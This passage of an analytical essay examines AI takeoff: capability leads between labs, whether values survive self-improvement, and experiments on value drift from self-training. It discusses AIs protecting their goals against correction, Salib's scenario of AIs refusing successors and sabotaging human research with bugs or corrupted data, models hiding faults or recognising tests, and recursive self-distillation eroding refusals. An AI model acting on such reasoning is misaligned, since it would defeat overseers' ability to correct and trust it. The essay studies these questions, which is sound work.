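Burtsev compares three illustrative configurations. "Effort" is baseline research productivity relative to his single-developer scenario with a gain of 3, and each time is for the first developer to get there.

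| Configuration | Effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed configuration, the leader's own number is exactly 1 and its two rivals' numbers are below 1. They share little, so differences in their internal feedback gradually widen the gaps between them. In the open ecosystem, all three numbers are below 1, and the amplification comes from sharing. The open ecosystem involves the least effort but gets from AGI to superintelligence fastest. Global competition involves the most effort and reaches AGI first. Each bloc's number is below 1 alone, and exchange between the leading blocs raises the combined number to about 1.15, but improvements spread slowly and unevenly.

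Burtsev made up these values and changed effort, delay and internal feedback along with openness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of openness. In the two-laboratory example, which does isolate it, more sharing shrinks the leader's advantage and speeds up the group. People who fear a single dominant laboratory may therefore want the opposite policies from people who fear a rapid takeoff.

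A proposal on Simon Willison's weblog has this problem. It would forbid the laboratory with the top-ranked model to use that model for frontier AI research, but let everyone else use it, so that "the frontier doesn't advance". In the example, if A can't use its own model, A's own number drops to zero and the spectral radius falls from 1.1 to 0.88. But if wider access doubles what B gets from A, from 0.4 to 0.8, the spectral radius rises back to just above 1. The frontier would then advance again as soon as B overtook A.

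### How large the leads are now

The best public evidence on catching up comes from comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 ECI points, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it had estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

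Four months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag by almost a factor of two, compared with private benchmarks.

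More recent comparisons also point to a longer lag, at least for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and six to seven months in October in cyber capabilities.

The lag also depends on whether the follower is compared with the model it has matched or with the current leader. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on another combined index after only 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

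Followers have closed or narrowed such gaps before, at very different speeds. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first strong open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came out four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up.

Rivals may not need the leader's resources to stay close. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and came within 2 points of its score less than six months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, general progress would have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two in that time. Copying could explain some of the remaining gap, but so could an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch AI marks as speculative.

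The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In Epoch AI's table, the top score moved from OpenAI to Google and back twice between August 2025 and March 2026. By late May, the best listed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about 4 points of each other. Most of these scores have uncertainty ranges about 10 points wide, so some of the changes in the lead may be noise.

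If each ECI point raises research productivity by 3% to 9%, as roughly estimated earlier, the leader is about 13% to 40% more productive at research than a company 4 points behind. As of May 2026, advantages of that size hadn't let any company build a large lead.

A small lead could still become a large one once feedback is stronger. Copying takes time, and the same delay leaves a rival further behind when progress is faster. If a rival needs two months to work out a new method and train a model with it, it will stay at least two months behind. That lag is a 1.4-fold gap in capability when capability doubles every four months, and a fourfold gap when it doubles every month. AI that speeds up research would presumably speed up copying too, but long training runs would limit how much.

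AI companies now earn money by releasing their best models, which lets outsiders test them and rivals learn from them. If a model became more valuable for doing research than as a product, its developer might not release it. The gap between released models could then shrink while the gap between the companies' best models grew.

### Turning capability into power

A laboratory far ahead in capability still has to turn its lead into power that others can't resist. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that superintelligence would make this possible by compressing decades of military research into a short time. It cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive against the world's fourth-largest army.

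A four-month head start would amount to a 20-year lead in military technology only if military research were running 60 times as fast as usual. At ten times the usual speed, the lead would be a little over three years. The coalition that defeated Iraq had already built its weapons and trained people to use them. A laboratory with 20 years' worth of new designs would still need factories, which take longer than four months to build. Cyberattacks are the main exception, since they need little besides software and computers.

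Rivals could respond while the leader is pulling ahead. As Hanson understood him, Yudkowsky expected an AI to go from unnoticed to unstoppable within a few weeks, so others would have no chance to see the danger in time to destroy it. If a leader is visibly ahead for months, governments have time to regulate it, seize it, steal from it or attack it. Governments could also misjudge the danger, or attack a laboratory that was never close to dominating anyone.

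A real advantage doesn't guarantee domination. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use them to rule the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders and voters might not have accepted the slaughter that conquest would have required. If an AI, or a few people with an obedient one, had the advantage, any such restraint would have to come from their own values.

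## Would a system built from human data keep human values? The arguments

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe what they want, regret, admire and forbid. This gives some hope that AI systems will start out with something close to human values and keep them as they improve themselves. The hope depends on four claims:

- Human data carries enough information about human values.
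- Training makes a system act on those values, not merely describe them.
- Each version passes the values on to the next.
- The values still pick out what people care about when the system can do far more than people can.

All four have to hold for the argument to work. Someone who gives each a 90% chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the whole argument about a 66% chance. At 80% each, the chance falls to about 41%. A failure may not be permanent, because developers may notice it and step in.

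### What human text reveals

Today's models can discuss ethics fluently, so they have learned a lot about human values. For some purposes they may not need to know much about them. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that a system doesn't need a very accurate model of human preferences to predict that people expect an off button to work, or that they object to lies. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to invent a plan that does.

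One difficulty is that the data includes people's mistakes. A model trained only on text from 1700, for example, would have learned that most writers accepted slavery. Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) lists mistakes that people today may be making: they may give too much weight to a contemporary religion or ideology, they may admire moral certainty more than doubt, and many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them.

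That model would also have learned that some writers objected, and why. Text records how people argue and change their minds as well as what they believe, so it contains some of the information needed to correct its errors. The claim about information is therefore the best supported of the four, but it does not show which parts of the record a system will adopt.

### From describing values to acting on them

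A system can understand human values without sharing them, just as a fraudster may understand what the victim cares about. Developers therefore reward models for behaving well, not just for knowing what good behaviour is, and this clearly affects how models act. The objection is that a system can earn the reward while learning a different goal.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests in a virtual world. Each chest used up one key, and during training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves, which researchers call goal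 misgeneralisation.

Salib thinks this is the normal result of training by reward, for three reasons. Many goals correlate with the intended one during training, so a system will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of the others. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones, just as people plan their mornings around breakfast rather than how many descendants they will have. And developers discard systems that openly chase the reward itself, which removes some that learned the official goal too literally.

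Once a system has become good at pursuing the wrong goal, further training may refine that goal more easily than replace it with the right one. Two systems trained under the same rules could then end up with different goals because of chance differences early on.

The chest experiment is weaker evidence about language models than it looks, because its AI had not learned what keys are for. A language model has already learned from human text that people value keys for what they open. Training can build on that understanding, which may make the intended goal the easiest one to learn. But a model that understands the intended goal also understands what its trainers want to see, and could learn to show them that instead. Good behaviour in training would not reveal which of the two it had learned.

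A system based on a human brain would start with a person's own motives, so it wouldn't have to infer human motives from writing. According to the summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, Chalmers recommended gradual uploading, in which a computer takes over the functions of a person's brain bit by bit, followed by enhancement. He meant this as a way for people to join a world that already has superintelligent machines. For the first AI systems, he instead advised building in appropriate values and starting them in virtual worlds. An uploaded person would bring only their own values, and the enhancement could change them. Salib argues that even running a simulated brain much faster would make it very different from the original person, because it would have other opportunities and find the slow physical world awkward to deal with.

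### Why an agent might protect its goals

There is a well-known reason to expect an AI to pass on whatever values it has. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. If its goal is to cure diseases, it can predict that a version of itself whose only goal is to play chess will cure fewer of them, so it has a reason to refuse the change. It has the same reason to give its goals to any successor it designs.

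Christiano quotes the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's claim that "almost all systems [will] protect their utility functions from modification". A utility function is a formal description of what an agent wants. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and counts it, along with survival and acquiring resources, among the aims that are useful for almost any final goal.

If this is right, the values of the first highly capable systems could matter more than any other starting condition. But a system would protect bad values as much as good ones. If its values were slightly wrong, it would have a reason to stop people from correcting them.

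Omohundro allowed an exception for agents that have preferences about their own utility functions, but he regarded such cases as somewhat pathological. Christiano expects them to be the normal case for powerful AI. If an AI tries to do what its overseer wants, and the overseer wants to be able to change its goals, protecting those goals would go against what the AI is trying to do.

An agent that wants to preserve its goals must also be able to do so. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asks whether a self-improving program would have to keep some of its code, such as its goals, unchanged from one generation to the next, like the stretches of DNA that many species share. This would be a good safeguard for a program whose goals are written in a single page of code, but a neural network's goals are spread over billions of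 parameters that also do other work, so nobody knows which ones to keep unchanged.

### Trusting a successor

Suppose an AI changes itself only after proving that the change is safe, and it plans to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, the AI has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same system of logic, this amounts to proving that its own proofs are always right.

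Because of Löb's theorem, no consistent system of logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. Such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. If it could prove this for every P, it could prove every statement, including 1 = 2. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. An AI that requires such a proof before approving a successor can still approve one that uses a weaker logic, but that successor would need an even weaker logic for its own successor, and so on.

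This rules out one kind of certainty, but not reasonable confidence. Developers don't prove that their models are safe, and the Darwin Gödel Machine also relied on tests rather than proofs. The practical problem is that small risks add up. If each version has a 99% chance of passing on its values, the chance that they survive 100 versions is about 37%. If each version has a 99.9% chance, it is about 90%.

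Yampolskiy compares the build-up of errors in a self-improving system to the build-up of mutations in living things. A harmless error is hard to detect, so later versions inherit it and add others. Together the errors may eventually make the system work badly or misjudge the quality of the next version, which would let in more errors. But he suspects that a slightly modified program is easier to check than a completely new one, which is a reason to make changes in small steps.

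### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Salib argues that the difficulty of trusting a successor could affect takeoff. People have reason to fear AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals. An AI that could build a better AI would have the same reason to fear it, so it might decline to build it. By "fear", Salib means only that the AI acts as if it were afraid.

In his example, people train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the shape of a clip. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is more efficient, and learns to value casting. Measured by the reward, the successor is an improvement, but to the first AI it is a dangerous failure, because it will take metal away from bending.

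The first AI can copy the official reward, a short piece of code. It can't copy its own goal of bending metal into a different network, because it doesn't know how its parameters represent that goal. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people. Even an exact copy may not be safe, because if the AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, the copy's goal will be to maximise the metal that the copy bends, and the two will compete.

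Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib expects AIs to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, because nearly everyone can understand the risk, few people can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would stop at roughly human level until it could align its successors. Salib therefore predicts a plateau where others predict a takeoff, "at least if AIs have their way".

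He also argues that AIs could stick to this collectively. Only a few might be capable enough to matter, and they might show one another their code to prove their intentions. They could also sabotage human research, for example by adding bugs to code or corrupting data, to stop people from building something that threatens them all.

The argument assumes that refusing to help design a successor would preserve the AI's goals, but it often wouldn't, because developers replace their models every few months anyway. If an AI thinks a successor has a 60% chance of sharing its goals with its help and a 30% chance without it, it should help, even though 60% is poor. Sabotage would avoid this choice, but only if the AI could get away with it.

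An AI could also improve itself in ways that leave its goals mostly unchanged. Salib considers moving to faster hardware relatively low-risk, though slow and hard to hide. The AI could instead rewrite the software around a fixed model, as coding agents already do.

So far, AI systems have shown little sign of reluctance to build better ones. When Salib first posted the argument in May 2023, GPT-4 could already explain why an AI might fear a better one. Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, some of it presumably for building the next Claude. This doesn't refute Salib, since Claude may not have the self-centred goals that his argument depends on. But if Claude lacks those goals, the argument doesn't apply to the systems now speeding up AI research.

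A plateau would give people time to solve alignment before AIs did. If AIs solved it first, drift would stop, but the values of whichever AI had solved it would become permanent. A successor would not undo an accidental change either, because, as Salib notes in a shorter version of the paper, an AI whose values had drifted would want to protect its new ones.

### Changes to data and changes to algorithms

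An AI can improve the data used to train its successor or the algorithms. Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler tentatively argue that changes to the data are the greater threat to values. They compare this to human history, in which values have changed mostly because of changes in the culture people learn from, rather than in their brains.

They give three reasons. First, a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while a change of architecture seems unlikely to make it more hostile or more biased. Second, when they wrote, in the early days of GPT-4, AI was closer to automating improvements to data than to architecture. Third, a new algorithm seems unlikely to make existing alignment methods useless. They expected that a model that replaced attention, a central component of today's language models, could still learn from human feedback after some adjustment.

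One example is a model that removes "factually implausible" passages from the data for the next model. If it has a slight bias against some group of people, it will judge favourable passages about them implausible more often than hostile ones. Suppose favourable and hostile passages are equally common at first, and each generation removes 10% of the remaining favourable ones and none of the hostile ones. After ten generations, 26% of the passages left are favourable. In practice the change would probably speed up, because each model would learn a stronger bias from the data it received. Political opinions and styles of writing could become more extreme in the same way.

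The meanings of words could also shift from one model to the next. Pope and colleagues mention that training models to get the right answers to math problems can make their written reasoning less accurate, even as their answers improve. If successive models gradually came to understand "honest" differently, each could follow the instruction to be honest as faithfully as the last and still be less honest in the sense people intended.

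These examples are convincing, but the comparison with algorithms is less convincing. Pope and colleagues count the loss function, the formula that scores a model during training, as part of the algorithm. It determines what training rewards, so changing it could easily change a model's values. Their point about automation is also out of date, since AI now writes much of the code for AI research too. The safest conclusion is that a change that looks purely technical may still change a model's values, and that data needs at least as much checking as code.

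### Familiar values in unfamiliar conditions

Values can also fail without drift, if a system becomes able to do things that nobody had in mind when it learned those values. "Don't manipulate people" is a fairly clear rule for a salesperson, but much less clear for a system that can predict how every possible wording of an answer would affect the listener's later choices.

Greater capability should help a system understand what people want, though it won't necessarily make the system care more about it. Christiano argues that a smarter system is less likely to misjudge what its overseer wants, so if near-future models predict human wishes well enough, their superintelligent successors should too.

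Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) compares the problem to building a new type of cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The builders can repair leaks and balance loads until the ship passes every test, but it must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To guarantee that, they have to work out how a storm differs from the lake and strengthen parts that have never failed. For AI, the storm is the situation after a system has run many research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

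Gillen uses examples from human psychology to illustrate what might go wrong. People can have desires that they don't notice until they have the means to satisfy them. They can behave well out of habit, then drop the habit once they examine it closely. They can also be guided by an imagined mentor, then lose that guidance once they know the mentor's blind spots. In each case, their earlier behaviour would have given no warning. Chalmers's advice to build the first AI systems in virtual worlds faces the same difficulty, because a system's behaviour in a virtual world might not show how it would behave outside it.

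One reply is that developers could increase a system's capabilities slowly and test it throughout, so that it never faces a situation for which it has had no preparation. Gillen doubts that this would help much, since a system that had discovered it no longer wanted correction would by then be clever enough to hide it. He thinks the method is almost certain to fail. That is too confident, because his estimate rests, as he says, on a gut-level judgement about how many undetectable faults are plausible. He admits that looking for such faults could lead him to overestimate the risk, but thinks that failing to imagine others could lead him to underestimate it. Engineers can compare a new ship with thousands of others that have been through storms, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

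### Three ways for an error to develop

How much the starting values matter depends on what each generation does with the errors it inherits. Suppose that a single number measures the gap between a system's values and human values, and that every new generation adds an error of 1 point. If nobody corrects the errors, the gap grows without limit. If each generation first removes 20% of the gap it inherits, then

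new gap = 0.8 × old gap + 1

and the gap settles at 5 points, because 20% of 5 is exactly the 1 point that the next error adds. A third possibility is that each generation makes the inherited gap 20% larger, as a biased filter might.

| What each generation does to the gap it inherits | Start at 0: after 10 generations | Start at 20: after 10 generations | Start at 0: after 20 generations | Start at 20: after 20 generations |
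|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20% | 26 | 150 | 187 | 953 |
| Leaves it alone | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Removes 20% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

A difference in starting values can therefore grow, persist or fade, as a lead in capability can. With correction, after 20 generations a system that began 20 points from human values is almost as close to them as one that began with a perfect copy.

The errors may not all go in the same direction. If each is equally likely to be 1 point one way or the other, many cancel out, and the typical gap after 100 uncorrected generations is about 10 points instead of 100. They don't cancel out when something pushes every generation the same way, for example if users always give higher ratings to flattery.

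In the table, each generation is corrected towards the original human values. A model that compared itself only with its immediate parent could remove 20% of the newest error but none of the older error, so the gap would grow by 0.8 points per generation indefinitely. This is a reason to keep the original human data, which also guards against model collapse. Pope and colleagues cite work in which mixing in just 1% of the old data preserved almost all of a model's earlier performance. But that result was about skills, and nobody knows how much old data it would take to preserve values.

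#### Small errors, large losses

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* suggests that a 5-point gap could be a disaster even if errors don't grow from one generation to the next. He thinks human values have many parts, and that losing just one could make the future worthless.

For example, Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without anyone being conscious to enjoy them, although he isn't sure this is possible. He claims that more than one kind of error would be fatal by itself, though not every error would be.

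Yudkowsky disputes the argument that a superintelligence would have boredom anyway, because any capable agent has to explore and boredom is useful for that. He says such an agent would explore only as long as exploring was useful, and then repeat the best thing it had found. People want some novelty for its own sake, and an agent without that desire has no reason to acquire it.

Whether a small error is fatal depends a lot on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a system has 100 units of effort to divide between pleasure, x, and novelty, y, and that the result is worth √(xy) to people. An even split is worth 50. A system that values pleasure somewhat too much and divides its effort 60 to 40 gets about 49. A system that doesn't value novelty at all puts all its effort into pleasure, and the result is worth nothing.

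The same thing happens if the system gives weight to both but treats them as interchangeable. If it maximises 0.51x + 0.49y, it spends everything on pleasure, because each unit of pleasure scores slightly higher. Its weights are almost perfect, but it hasn't learned that people want some of each.

Yudkowsky wrote his essay long before modern language models. A system trained on human text is unlikely to overlook boredom completely, because people often complain about it. It could more easily get a trade-off slightly wrong, or misjudge how much of one good can make up for the loss of another. The toy calculation suggests that slightly wrong weights are survivable if the system keeps a balance between goods, but not if it pursues whichever scores best to the extreme.

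#### A start that corrects itself

Christiano thinks people who expect any mistake to end in disaster are too pessimistic. A normal agent passes on its errors because it wants its successors to share its own preferences. A corrigible agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences still wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences, because it knows the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one.

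Many different starting points would then lead to the same result, which Christiano calls a broad basin of attraction. He compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along a ravine rather than on a balance beam, where they could fall at any moment. Developers would need to make the first system close enough to corrigible, but wouldn't have to give it a perfect copy of human values.

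This doesn't work for every AI that accepts correction. If an AI does so only because it thinks it shares its overseer's long-term aims, a slight difference between their aims could make them opponents. Christiano's version depends on the AI caring about what the overseer wants now, including the overseer's wish to stay in control.

A series of systems can start in the basin and still leave it if the errors are too large. Suppose the 20% correction works only while the gap is below 4 points, and that a system further away no longer seeks correction. A series that starts at 0 reaches 3.95 points in the seventh generation and 4.16 in the eighth. After that, the gap grows by a full point each generation. If the basin were 10 points wide, the gap would level off near 5, even for a series that started at 9. So the basin's width has to be judged against the size of the errors, and nobody has measured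 either.

Gillen objects that correction works only on errors someone can detect. Suppose half of each new error is visible and half is hidden. The visible part of the gap settles at 2.5 points, so the series looks stable from the outside, but the hidden part grows by half a point every generation and reaches 10 points after 20. A corrigible AI could help look for hidden errors, but Gillen thinks that for the most important ones it would, like its developers, be guessing about its future behaviour.

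Wei Dai points out that the overseers' own values may be distorted. Correction would then bring the AI closer to what the overseers currently want, which may not be what they would want if they thought more carefully. Dai argues that for corrigibility to lead to good values in the end, there must also be a basin around human values, so that people and AI together can correct people's mistakes. But if there is such a basin, an AI that had tried to learn human values directly could also end up with good values, which would remove some of corrigibility's advantage.

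One commenter on Dai's post guesses that the basin is thin in some dimensions and thick in others. It may be harder to go badly wrong about how to reason than about particular moral questions, and good habits of reasoning can expose mistakes in both. A system that started with good enough habits could remove mistakes faster than it made new ones. Christiano admits that his argument is informal, and that some small changes to a system would certainly take it out of the basin. His argument depends on those changes being unlikely in practice.

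#### The same destination from any start

If all self-improving systems ended up the same, their starting values wouldn't matter. Yampolskiy's "RSI Convergence Theory" is about convergence in software architecture, not goals. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, systems will reach it by different routes, then shorten their code to run faster until they all arrive at the shortest program with that level of ability.

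He says this could fail if intelligence has no limit, if several programs are equally short, or if the systems are specialised for different environments. His paper also surveys obstacles that could stop self-improvement long before it reaches any limit.

Even if Yampolskiy is right about architecture, the systems wouldn't necessarily have the same goals. He expects them to resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computation to maximise a reward. AIXI receives its reward from outside, so two identical AIXI agents could pursue opposite goals if their rewards differed. He also speculates that the converged systems would see themselves as one agent, and that humanity could learn its own ultimate values by observing them. His argument about short programs doesn't support either claim. If anything, pressure for short code would work against human values, which take a long time to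 describe.

Systems with very different starting values could also end up with the same ones if moral truths exist and any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and adopt them. Salib mentions this possibility but has little confidence in it. Yudkowsky rejects it because he thinks an agent that only wants paper clips would have no reason to care about a moral argument. Even if this convergence happened, it might not be reassuring, because the moral truths could differ from what people value.

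Systems could also converge on worse aims. Resources and technical skill are useful for almost any goal, so each generation has a reason to pursue them even if it didn't inherit that aim. Concern for people is much less useful to a system that no longer depends on them. If values were copied carelessly for long enough, useful aims such as gaining resources and skill would be the most likely to survive.

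### Whether selection by developers prevents drift

The most practical reason to expect that values won't drift far is that companies test their models, retrain the ones that misbehave and choose which version to build on. Random changes to a model's values would have to go unnoticed by people looking for them, and developers would never build on a version that openly threatened them.

How well testing works depends on what developers do with models that fail. Suppose that 20 out of 100 candidate models have bad values, and that tests catch 15 of the 20. If the developers discard those 15, then 5 of the remaining 85 models, or about 6%, are bad. If they instead retrain the 15 until they pass, and this repairs the values of 10 but only teaches the other 5 to pass the tests, then 10 of the 100 models are bad. In both cases, every remaining model passes the tests.

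Gillen's main worry about current methods is that they hide bad behaviour without removing its cause. Developers can easily make a bad behaviour disappear by adding examples of it to the training data, but they can't tell whether the cause is gone too. If it remains, they have lost the evidence that anything was wrong.

Even strict selection leaves some risk in each generation. If 6% of the models that pass are bad, a series of ten independent choices has a 45% chance of including at least one bad model. Later testing might still catch the problem, as Christiano would expect if the bad model were still corrigible. But a model that wasn't corrigible might by then be helping to design the tests.

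Developers also select for models that sell, score well on benchmarks and speed up research, and they will sometimes choose a more capable version over a better-behaved one. Users have an influence too. Pope and colleagues describe how someone could get a chatbot to express an opinion and then rate the answer highly. If the company trains on those ratings, later models might learn the same opinion.

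Developers can reduce the danger of hidden faults by checking models with tests kept out of training. These tests help much less when a model recognises that it is being tested, or when a fault appears only once a system has more power than any test can safely give it.

The people who do the selecting may change as well. Another commenter on Dai's post imagines an AI that sincerely accepts correction over several human generations. People grow up in a society the AI has helped shape, and they correct the AI according to the values they learned there. Each step could look reasonable to the people who approved it, but the process could still settle in one of several very different places. In an extreme case, people might spend their lives with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and not ask the AI to change anything.

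## What happens to values when models are trained on their own output

If each generation of AI helps train the next, small changes in values could add up, or correction could limit them. Researchers have started to test this by letting models train on their own answers, rewrite their own instructions or repair other models. Most of these experiments use small models and short loops, and measure narrow behaviours, such as how often a model chooses a gamble or complies with a harmful request.

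### How a judge shifts a value

Suppose a model writes many answers to each question, a judge keeps the ones it prefers, and the model trains on those. Each answer also has a score out of 100 for some value, such as willingness to take risks. Animal breeders face a similar problem when they choose which animals will be parents, and their equation works here too:

change per round = spread × correlation × selection strength

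The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, and the correlation is between those scores and the judge's preferences. Selection strength is how many standard deviations the kept answers lie above the average in the judge's own ranking. It is about 0.8 for a judge that keeps the top half of a large pool. With a spread of 10 points and a correlation of 0.3, the kept answers score 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points above the average. If the model learns to write answers like those, its average rises by 2.4 points.

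A judge can shift a value without scoring it directly. If it gives confident answers higher scores, and confident answers tend to recommend risks, it will make the model more willing to take risks. A stricter judge shifts the value faster. Keeping only the top tenth of answers gives a selection strength of about 1.75, which moves the average by 5.3 points a round.

Selection also needs variety, but a model that trains on a narrow selection of its own answers tends to write more uniform ones. If the spread stayed at 10 points, the value would move 24 points in ten rounds. If the spread instead shrank by 20% each round, the steps would be 2.4 points, 1.9, 1.5 and so on, and would never add up to more than 12 points.

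A small experiment with two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, shows that this equation works fairly well for language models. The experimenter first trained the models to favour gambles or to write insecure code. Then, in each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those two. Between rounds, the experimenter measured the value on separate prompts. For models trained to favour gambles, the value was the share of answers that took the risky option. For models trained to write insecure code, it was how insecure their coding habits were by their own description.

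Keeping two answers out of six gives a selection strength close to 1, so spread times correlation should roughly predict how far the kept answers differ from the rest. Over 367 rounds, this product accounted for about 80% of the variation. Measurements from the first round alone also predicted where the value would end up, with an average error of 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 43 points for a forecast of no change. The value moved mostly in the early rounds.

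The starting value was only one of the starting conditions that mattered, since the same model's value could rise or fall depending on the judge. One run had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale when the experimenter switched to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer, and the value came back down. In another run, the answers had become so similar that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the original model restored some variety, and the judge could move the value again. The experimenter tried each intervention only once.

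The forecasts failed on a set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, where the value rose in some runs and fell in others. The correlation between the judge's preferences and the value depends on which answers the judge sees, and those change as the model trains. If the correlation starts near zero, small random differences could decide its sign. The experiment covered only two traits and a few rounds, and what a model writes about its coding habits is weaker evidence than its code.

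### Drift without a judge

The breeders' equation assumes that the model faithfully reproduces the answers it trains on. The Price equation, a more general result from evolutionary theory, drops that assumption:

change in the average = effect of selection + change in transmission

The second term covers any change that training causes by itself. Suppose each round of training makes a model 1 point more reckless, whichever answers the judge keeps. A judge with a correlation of −0.3 removes 2.4 points a round, so recklessness still falls by 1.4. If the judge is worse at spotting recklessness and its correlation is −0.1, it removes only 0.8 points, so recklessness rises by 0.2 every round even though the judge always selects against it.

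The second term can be very large. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) took models that refused harmful requests and trained them on their own safe answers. The models ended up complying with almost everything, even though no judge was choosing unsafe answers.

The method, self-distillation, uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request plus some extra text, such as a hint or feedback. The student receives only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The aim is usually to make the model behave as if it had the extra text when it doesn't. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next step.

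Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 20 harmful requests that Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B at first refused or answered safely. The extra text was a fixed phrase, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding either phrase to a request did not make the original models more compliant.

By contrast, training on the 20 requests with "Excellent" made both models comply with far more unsafe requests. Phi-4 initially complied with 26% of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and with 94% after four passes through the 20 requests, or 80 small updates. Qwen3 went from 31% to 97% in six passes. Phi-4 reached 89% when trained with "I like Owls" instead. With "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same.

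In these runs, the model saw the phrase while writing its practice answers. When only the teacher saw it, the effect was usually smaller but still large. Compliance reached 47% to 57% with "Excellent", and 73% for Qwen3 with the phrase about owls.

Two control experiments suggest that the recursion causes the rise in compliance with harmful requests. In one, the original model remained the teacher throughout. In the other, the model trained in the ordinary way on the same 20 safe answers. Compliance didn't rise in either.

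A toy calculation shows how recursion could make such a difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening its reply to a harmful request with "Sure", and the extra phrase raises the odds of that opening by a tenth. A student that copies a fixed teacher ends up at about 1.1% and stays there. If each student instead becomes the next teacher and the phrase keeps having the same effect, the odds grow by a tenth every round and the chance passes 50% after 49 rounds.

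Abdel Sadek and colleagues hypothesize that something like this happened. The models' probabilities changed most in the first few words of their answers, where earlier research had found that safety training has most of its effect. The researchers don't know which phrases are dangerous or why.

Mixing in harmless questions, such as how many days are in a leap year, gave little protection. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent", when the phrase was in the model's context while it wrote its answers.

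| Training requests | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 99% | 88% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 94% | 84% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Only harmless, specially selected | 70% | 83% |

The harmless requests in the last row were specially selected, and requests chosen at random did not cause misalignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took answers from a model that the earlier training had already made unsafe, and used them to search for harmless requests whose updates would push a safe model in the same direction. The result shows that harmless content in each training example doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that ordinary harmless data is likely to cause misalignment. The same search could help developers remove risky examples.

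They also replaced the fixed phrase with feedback from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen3 model. Its instructions were to accept refusals and say something positive about every answer, and at first it praised the refusals. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. Praise may be part of the explanation, because once the model began giving unsafe answers, the simulated user praised those too. Real users who are polite about everything could give similar feedback. But praise can't be the whole explanation, because compliance reached as much as 64% when the simulated user only stated a preference before each answer, such as a liking for clear explanations.

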